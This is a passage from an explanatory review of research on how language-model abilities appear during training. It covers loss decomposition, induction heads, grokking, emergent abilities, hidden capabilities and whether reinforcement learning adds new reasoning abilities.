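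We cannot tell from the total loss whether a model learns each token suddenly or gradually. In experiments on artificial data, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) used the typical shape of one token's improvement and the times at which the model learned different tokens to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. The result depended mostly on the times and much less on the shape. Replacing every sudden drop with a gentler one at about the same time would therefore leave the total almost unchanged.

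Some of the changes behind a smooth curve are themselves gradual. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how clearly language models represent a number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10. Both of its measures rose smoothly from the start of training. Smooth loss curves probably average over a mixture of abrupt and gradual changes, and telling which are which requires measuring them separately.

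### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra track the loss on each example separately, because a skill may help with only some examples. They also split each example's loss by direction, because one example may depend on several skills.

A direction here is a particular combination of changes to the parameters. Each training step changes all the parameters together, but one can split it into parts, just as one can split a walk to the north-east into a northward part and an eastward part. The change in the loss on example $x$ is then approximately

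$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\big)\,\big(b\cdot\Delta\theta\big)$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters and $b$ stands for each direction in turn. The first bracket is the slope of the loss on this example in that direction, and the second is how far training moved the model that way. The researchers add a small correction for curvature. If a step lowers the loss by 0.3 along one direction and raises it by 0.1 along another, an ordinary loss curve shows only a fall of 0.2.

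A model's weights can change in millions of directions. The researchers chose the directions where the average loss curved most sharply at various points in training, then discarded those along which the loss rose overall. For each remaining direction, they added up each example's changes in loss over time and grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

The first test of the method used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best group from ordinary loss curves, 51 percent of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97 percent in the best group from the new method. The new method's group contained 74 percent of the relevant carries, so it missed about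 a quarter of them.

The researchers then looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. They repeated the analysis with other ways of dividing the loss.

| How the loss was divided | Carries in the best group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By example only | 51% | 0% |
| By example and individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| By example and random direction | 90% | 3% |
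| By example and sharply curved direction | 97% | 36% |

Even random directions isolated the skill of carrying fairly well, which suggests that the skill is a real feature of how the model learned and not a product of one choice of directions. The share of hidden breakthroughs depended more on that choice, falling from 36 to 3 percent with random directions, so it cannot be used to estimate how much learning is abrupt in general.

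The definition of a breakthrough is also loose. The researchers found where each curve bent most sharply and counted a group if this point came, on average, after step 1,000. Even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend, so the 36 percent measures how often the main change came late, not how sudden it was. Some of the curves do show clear drops while the ordinary loss on the same examples barely changes.

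The second model had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia. The researchers kept 26 of their 30 original directions, and 22 of those had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss along one direction dropped suddenly. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves instead revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

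Along another direction, the model improved on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor", but got worse on similar phrases, such as items in a list. Gains in one group partly cancel losses in the other, so averaging the two hides the size of the changes as well as their timing.

Both models are tiny by current standards, and the method needs many closely spaced checkpoints, which take a lot of storage and compute to save and analyse for a large model. Finding a sudden change along one direction also does not identify the mechanism behind it. The researchers showed when carrying improved, but they did not trace the circuit that performs it.

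### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Researchers have identified the circuit behind induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. These heads form during a short period early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text.

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after this period. The model had learned to copy earlier text, so it became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

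Averaged over all tokens, the improvements outweighed the declines, and the total loss briefly fell faster. This small bump in the loss curve was the only point in training at which the fall sped up. Olsson and colleagues note that many abilities people find interesting, such as arithmetic, would be "microscopic" on the same curve.

If an ability improves a fraction $q$ of predictions by an average of $\Delta$ nats, it lowers the overall loss by $q\Delta$. An arithmetic skill that improved one token in 100,000 by 2 nats would lower the loss by 0.00002 nats. A skill that improved every token by 0.05 nats would lower it 2,500 times as much. The bump in the loss was visible because repetition is common in ordinary text.

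The timing alone does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues considered that models might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which would produce both induction heads and other useful mechanisms. To test causation more directly, they changed the model's design so that induction heads could form more easily.

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key for each earlier token. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, which normally has to come from an earlier layer. A model with only one layer therefore cannot form induction heads, and one-layer models never gained much from earlier text. In the "smeared key" design, each key is a mixture:

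$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key of the $j$th token, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. When $s$ is below 1, the key carries some information about the previous token, so the head does not need another layer to supply it.

With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text, and deeper models did so sooner than usual. The result counts against the alternative explanation, at least for the smallest models, because a one-layer model cannot combine layers. It also shows that induction heads are enough to produce a large improvement. Other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models, and the experiment provides only weak evidence about how much.

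### Smooth parts that combine into a jump

The formation of an induction head may be less abrupt than it looks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer models on an artificial task. A model saw two handwritten characters with a label for each, then another example of one of the characters, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed from one problem to the next, so memorising them did not help. For a long time the model had learned only to choose between the two labels it had seen, so its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent. Accuracy then rose suddenly to almost 100 percent.

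Many heads in the second layer acted as induction heads to some degree, and they duplicated each other's work. The strongest reached about 98 percent accuracy alone, and the others together did about as well without it. Removing any of the weaker heads made almost no difference. Experiments that test a component's importance by removing it may therefore underestimate it, since the remaining components may do the same job.

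Barez and colleagues interpret these results as many heads developing gradually and together producing a sharp change. But Singh and colleagues also trained models with only one working head in the second layer, and these still improved suddenly, although somewhat later. The jump therefore does not depend on combining the effects of many heads.

Singh and colleagues attribute the sudden drop in loss to the way the parts of the circuit depend on each other. One part attaches information about the preceding token, another finds the match, and a third copies the label to the output. The researchers fixed some of these parts in their finished state from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. When it had only copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly. The curve was also much smoother when it had only matching left to learn. When it had to learn all three parts together, the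 loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped suddenly.

This happens because each part is of little use until the others work. Suppose performance depends on the product $abc$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure the quality of the three parts, and the target is 1. With a squared-error loss, training improves $a$ at a rate of

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three values are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If all three are 0.5, it is about 0.22, or 22 times as fast. The parts improve slowly while all of them are poor, then speed each other up as they get better. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is $1-a$, which gives a smooth curve from the start.

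Adding more kinds of characters to the model's data slowed matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump. These results support the division into parts, although only in small models on an artificial task.

Many jumps add up to a smooth total if they happen at different times, but a jump can itself come from multiplying a few quantities that each grow smoothly. Both can happen in the same model. The three parts of a circuit may each improve gradually but together produce a sudden improvement, which is hard to see once it is averaged with thousands of others. The circuit can therefore change rapidly without a sudden cause.

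### What averaging cannot hide

Aggregation gives less support to the idea of a hidden core of general intelligence. Suppose a model has mastered half of the 1,000 tasks in the earlier test when a core ability forms and gives it a 20 percent chance of passing each of the others. Its average score would rise by 10 points overnight, a hundred times the usual daily gain. A broader test would not hide the jump, because the core would also raise the model's scores on the added tasks.

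Induction heads are the closest known example of a broad mechanism that forms quickly, and their formation visibly changed even the total loss curve. The change was small enough that someone with only a few checkpoints could have missed it. But a core that immediately made a model much better at most tasks should be far easier to notice.

A core could avoid this by having little effect when it forms. Averaging would then hide the initial change, but not the later improvement as the core became powerful. If that improvement were also gradual, something other than averaging would have to slow it, such as the lack of a complement the core needs.

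A core could also make other skills easier to learn without improving any of them immediately. As a rough illustration using the quantization model, suppose a core reduced the number of examples needed for each new skill from 100 to 10. In the model, this eventually has the same effect as ten times as much data. With the exponent measured for Pythia, the excess loss would fall by about 16 percent while the training data doubled, compared with about 5 percent without the core. The network would learn the new skills one after another, starting with the most common, so the loss curve would bend downwards without a jump. A researcher who had fitted the earlier trend carefully could see the bend, even though no single test score had jumped.

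## How gradual internal change can look sudden from outside

Conversely, a slow change inside a network can produce a sudden change in its score. The best-studied case is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on exercises generated from simple mathematical rules, and kept going long after the networks had learned every training example. For a long time, some networks did no better than guessing on examples outside the training set, but then they improved to perfect accuracy. This took longer when the training set was smaller.

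### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network. The task was addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

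The finished network turns each number into an angle. It represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency, and it does the same for $b$. It then combines the two angles, $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, with a standard identity from trigonometry:

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

A matching identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each possible answer $c$ with approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A full turn of the circle doesn't change a cosine, so the network needs no separate step to wrap from 112 back to 0.

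A single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 percent.

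Once they knew the method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, and it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the circular method for answers it had memorised.

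| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

The circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs without showing up in the ordinary loss curves. The jump came in the last period, when the network was losing its memorised answers.

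Ruthenis described a grokking model as improving at the moment its machinery is complete, but in Nanda and colleagues' network most of the machinery was in place well before performance improved. This lag gives some support to the idea that a mechanism can exist before it shows in performance. But this mechanism formed gradually and had a sudden effect, the reverse of Ruthenis's weak core.

### Competition with memorised answers

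A partly formed circuit can go unnoticed because something else in the network is outvoting it. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest. On a pair it has not seen before, the circular method raises the logit of the right answer, while the machinery for memorised answers may raise the logit of a wrong one. If the right answer has logit $g$ and its only serious rival has logit $m$, the probability of the right answer is

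$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m-g}}$$

This is 5 percent when $g$ is 3 below $m$, 50 percent when they are equal and 95 percent when $g$ is 3 above. Accuracy changes even more sharply, because the answer switches from wrong to right when $g$ passes $m$. A steady change in the relative strength of $g$ and $m$ can therefore flip many answers within a short time.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed an explanation for the shift that relies on weight decay, a common feature of training that continually pushes parameters towards zero. Large logits usually require large parameters, but a circuit for the general rule can produce the same logits with smaller parameters than a circuit for memorising. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn. Training can then shrink the parameters by strengthening the general circuit and weakening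 the memorising one.

In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time. When the network learned both circuits equally quickly, the delay disappeared. When the general circuit was less efficient, performance on new examples never improved.

The theory also led to untested predictions. Memorising requires larger weights with each extra training example, while the general circuit does not, so below some critical amount of data memorising should need smaller weights than the general circuit. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a small part of the data. Below a certain size, accuracy on the other examples fell to nearly zero, and the boundary was in the same place however strong the weight decay. Close to the boundary, they expected that some networks might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At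 least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that finished at 83 percent accuracy.

Confirmed predictions this unusual are good evidence for the theory, but it is incomplete because Power and colleagues also saw grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that some other tendency of ordinary training has an effect similar to weight decay's.

### Hidden progress without memorisation

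A plateau followed by a jump can also occur when there is nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave networks a sparse parity problem, the kind of puzzle Michaud and colleagues later used for their 500 subtasks. The task is to tell whether the number of 1s at a few positions in a string of bits is odd or even. The networks received new random strings at every step, so they could not succeed by remembering old ones.

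With 50 bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess with two of the three positions right is no more accurate than a coin toss, so accuracy doesn't show that it is close. For a long time the networks were wrong about half the time, and then their errors rapidly disappeared.

Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant positions grew throughout the plateau. Other evidence also suggests that training did not find these positions by random search. If it had, a few lucky networks should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time a network needed also depended heavily on its starting parameters and little on which random strings it received. Nanda and colleagues took the idea of a progress measure from this work.

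Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network that multiplies several weighted sums together. With three relevant positions, one in each sum, the weight $w$ on each of them grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

By $t = 0.5$ the weight has only doubled, and by $t = 0.9$ it has grown tenfold. It grows continuously, but for most of that time the many irrelevant positions hide its effect on the answer. Barak and colleagues proved that, with enough inputs, such a network has an error of at least 49 percent for almost all of its training. The growth speeds up for the same reason as in Singh and colleagues' three-part circuit, where each part became more useful as the others improved.

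### The dispute over emergent abilities

Similar jumps appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters scored no better than chance, but Google's PaLM scored above chance at 540 billion.

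Much of this suddenness may come from how researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, its accuracy on each step is $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
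|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct steps but hardly changes overall success, shown in the final column. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds two more and raises overall success by 32 points. This threshold effect comes from the measurement. A small test makes the effect stronger, because a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 has a 91 percent chance of completing none of 100 such tasks and so appearing to have no ability.

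Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they scored answers by the number of wrong digits, instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. But the family had only four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so the results cannot rule out a jump between two of them.

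They also examined reported cases from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for an exact match or for ranking the right option first. This doesn't mean that 92 percent of the jumps would vanish under another score. They could check this directly for Google's LaMDA models, and the jumps vanished under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

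Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were still close to random. But they thought strict scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose a category. Schaeffer and colleagues could answer that such tasks have a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, not that language models never have any.

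A strict score may still be the one that matters. Barak's Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result. Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simpler steps until someone has solved it, so steady improvement in an underlying quantity may not help with forecasting. On this view, the jump in visible capability is real in the sense that the model suddenly completes tasks it used to fail, even if nothing inside it changed abruptly.

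### Jumps that survive smoother scores

Some sudden improvements remain when the score has no threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. All three scores began to improve once a model's training loss had fallen below a certain level, so the turning point does not come only from counting right answers. However, it is a change in the curve's slope, which could result from either a gradual or an abrupt change of mechanism.

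Most charts of performance against size show one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained 200 small networks at each size, identical except for their random starting parameters and the order of their data. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, depending on whether the networks had learned to handle longer numbers. The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on the model's loss.

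Larger networks succeeded more often, and this alone can produce a jump on a chart. Suppose successful networks score 90 percent and failed ones 5 percent, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average over many networks rises in even steps of 17 points, but a chart with only one network at each size would probably show a leap of 85 points somewhere. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt threshold. When they varied depth, successful networks first appeared suddenly at three layers, well before the size at which most networks succeeded.

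The researchers found the same division in the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a real language model. They made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values, and trained them further on news articles mixed with 10 percent MMLU questions. One group of models ended up near 0 percent on MMLU, and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the result is better evidence about learning a format than about acquiring knowledge or reasoning.

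Both sides of the dispute have to concede something. Networks of the same size can differ sharply in what they have learned, and better scoring does not remove the difference. But when a chart shows a jump between two sizes, the underlying chance of success may still rise smoothly with size. Comparing networks after training also cannot show how quickly each one acquired the ability.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia language models through training, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random starts for each. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger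 models.

The attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, changed over the same interval. Two important heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the tokens the task required. Baherwani and colleagues then copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint. This recovered most of the gain, which is strong evidence that the new patterns caused the improvement.

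In these models, mechanism and performance changed together, without the long hidden build-up seen in grokking. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of a 143,000-step run, so "abrupt" means within about 0.7 percent of training. A gradual process could still fit inside that interval. The same could be true of induction heads, which formed within a similarly short window.

The evidence in recent publications is mixed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but that others persist, for example as differences between random starts. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) starts from Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism, uses internal measures instead of accuracy, and still finds discontinuous behaviour. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness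 of emergent abilities as contested. The choice of score explains many of the reported jumps, but for most of the others, nobody has shown what changed inside the model.

### From toy tasks to language models

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks that worked with images, language and molecules. According to Varma and colleagues, these networks grokked when their starting parameters were very large. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark could also eliminate grokking on the mathematical tasks where it usually appears, so the delay depends on training conditions as well as on the task.

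The long delay between memorising and generalising seems less likely in the main training of a large language model. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, their networks' training and test loss fell together. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise it all before generalising. They also need many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. Varma and colleagues expect these to vary widely in efficiency and in how fast a model learns them. In their theory, the sharp jump in grokking depends on having only two kinds of circuit.

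The parity result is more likely to carry over because it does not depend on repeated data. Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial task from 16 parity puzzles, in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sudden steps, and at each step the network had learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. They found something similar in the Pythia language models, where supplying the right attention patterns brought out an ability early. In both cases the slow part was learning what to attend to. This similarity is some evidence that the result carries over, but the language models were small and the tasks were narrow, such as continuing a pattern or working out which person a sentence refers to.

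Progress measures have been harder to transfer. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand one small network on one task, and they could define restricted and excluded loss only because they already knew which five frequencies the finished network used. Even then, they could not predict from these measures when the jump would come, which limits the measures' use as an early warning. Neither they nor Barak and colleagues offered a comparable measure for a broad ability such as reasoning or programming. If a large model suddenly starts to solve long problems, we therefore cannot tell from its test scores alone whether a new mechanism has just formed, an old one has overcome its competitors, or each step has gradually become more reliable.

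## Why an ability can be present before performance shows it

In grokking, a circuit can develop for thousands of training steps while memorised answers have more influence on the model's output. An ability may also work but go undetected because the usual test does not elicit it. Or a mechanism may exist but lack a complement, meaning another ability or resource it needs to improve performance.

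A better prompt can bring out an ability that already works, but it usually can't supply a missing part. Suppose one person in an office speaks fluent French, and a colleague knows French grammar but only fifty words. If nobody else there speaks French, neither of them will use it at work, but a phone call from Paris would soon reveal the difference.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

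In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found that an ability formed before ordinary prompts could elicit it. They trained small diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image that fits a description. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen.

With ordinary prompts, the models from some of five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and the others failed. But two other methods worked in every run from about step 6,000. One exaggerated the colour in the prompt, changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The other pushed the model's internal representation of the prompt towards "blue".

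Neither method worked much before step 6,000, and both began to work at about the same time, which is good evidence that they brought out an ability that had just formed. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-processing component from a finished model into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same step as the two methods had. At that point, the model could already draw the image but had not yet learned to connect the description to it.

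The delay can be much longer than 2,000 steps. In a test with photographs of celebrities, a model still could not produce women wearing hats from ordinary prompts after two million training steps, but from about step 500,000 researchers could get it to produce them by adjusting its internal activity.

These experiments come close to showing an abrupt change in mechanism with a delayed effect on performance, since the hidden ability appeared suddenly. But a delay does not make progress gradual. On a performance chart, the improvement would appear 2,000 steps late in one successful run and not at all in a failed run. A smooth curve would require something more, such as averaging many runs with different delays.

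The models were also tiny, and the researchers knew which ability to look for and which colour to exaggerate. Finding an ability that nobody suspects would be harder. A model may also perform below its ability without any indication in its output.

### Fine-tuning as an early look

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, can bring out more of a model's ability than a prompt can. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used it to forecast when larger models would begin to do better than chance.

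The researchers tested OpenLLaMA language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four standard tests, the smallest model scored at or near chance when given a few examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, its later checkpoints scored higher. With more fine-tuning examples, the improvement appeared at earlier checkpoints.

They described a model's score as

$$\text{score} = A\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

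where $L$ is the model's loss on ordinary text, $B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ is the rate of improvement. The score stays flat until the loss falls below $E$, and then rises in a straight line. Fine-tuning on $D$ examples moves this turning point to

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. To forecast the turning point without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the handful of examples in the prompt.

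Using only the smallest model, the researchers predicted the turning point to within 0.1 nats on all four tests. They then left out its later checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the first model to beat guessing had used 4.3 times as much computing power as the last checkpoint needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on the test of school mathematics, 2.3 on grammar and 1.9 on common sense.

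They then tried APPS, a programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent of problems. They predicted that scores would start to improve in a larger version with about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because no LLaMA 2 model that large existed.

These results are strong evidence that weak models differ in ways their ordinary scores do not show. Two models can both score at chance while one is much closer to learning the task. But Snell and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning was revealing an ability the model already had or speeding up the formation of a new one. The effect of adding more examples may slightly favour the second explanation, because a model that already had the ability might need only enough training to learn what the test requires.

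### Counting attempts

Elicitation can also mean letting a model try again. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
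|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% | 2.5% |

In practice, nobody knows $p$. Researchers therefore collect $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ answers would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

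For example, if a model gives ten answers and two are correct, pass@5 is 78 percent. Averaged over a test, pass@1 measures how often the model is right, and pass@256 measures how many of the problems it can solve within 256 attempts.

As the bottom row of the table shows, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success will usually fail all 256 attempts, so a low pass@256 doesn't prove that the model can never solve the problem. Conversely, a model might find the right answer by luck if given enough attempts.

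### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Researchers use pass@k to debate whether reinforcement learning, the method behind recent gains in AI reasoning, gives models new abilities. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the base model (the model before this training) could already solve the same problems occasionally, reinforcement learning may only have made an existing ability reliable.

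Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this was largely what happened. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on problems it had not seen. Training raised the share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1 to 63.9 percent.

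Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30 percent of attempts and the second in 1 percent. Its pass@1 is 15.5 percent and its pass@256 is about 96 percent. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and reduces the rate on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

The same pattern appeared on a 30-problem mathematics competition, where the base model solved 23 problems at least once. A model trained from it solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's success. When Yue and colleagues read its answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24.

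Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the base model can set a limit. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training adjusts the probability of attempt $i$ according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the average over the attempts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. (A tiny constant keeps the formula from dividing by zero.) If every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts, a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 7.7 percent chance of at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds 0.01 percent of the time, the chance is 0.08 percent.

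In newer experiments, much of what the training changed had little to do with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the features training strengthened in a 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly concerned layout, such as starting a new step or marking the final answer. When they strengthened these features directly in the base model, its score under a grader that required the right format rose from 5 to 19 percent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5 percent. The share of correct answers, ignoring format, changed much less.

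Longer training did improve reasoning somewhat. After another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30 to 41 percent. But Du and colleagues tested the base version of a related model on 29 school problems that it had got wrong and the trained version had got right. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29.

A limit on the length of an answer can also hide an ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with their base models on physics and mathematics. With 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, many base models ran out of space before finishing, and 82 percent of the change in scores came from whether models finished in time. On one set of problems where a trained model had done better at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68 percent and the base models 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored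 80 percent.

Where the base models already had enough space, training mainly made them answer correctly more often. Yang counted a problem as newly solvable only if the base model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. After subtracting the problems that models lost by the same test, the net gain never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved and found that just five showed a real difference.

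The change can even affect few of the words in an answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model that solved 10 percent of competition problems before reinforcement learning and 19.3 percent afterwards. Forcing the base model to begin its answers with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2 percent. Letting the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 percent of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4 percent.

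Supplying the opening word is clearly elicitation, because the word contains no information about the problem. The other result is harder to interpret. The base model could write most of the solution, but it needed a trained model to choose the right word at the right moment, and knowing which word to choose may itself be an ability that the base model lacked.

### Building a method that the base model lacked

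Others argue that reinforcement learning can add abilities if it lasts long enough. The best-known example is *ProRL* (2025). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged training enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite many attempts. The 20 models Yang tested included a later version of the ProRL model. When answers were limited to the length used in its training, that model's whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within the limit. This counts against a large expansion of ability in physics, though not necessarily in other subjects.

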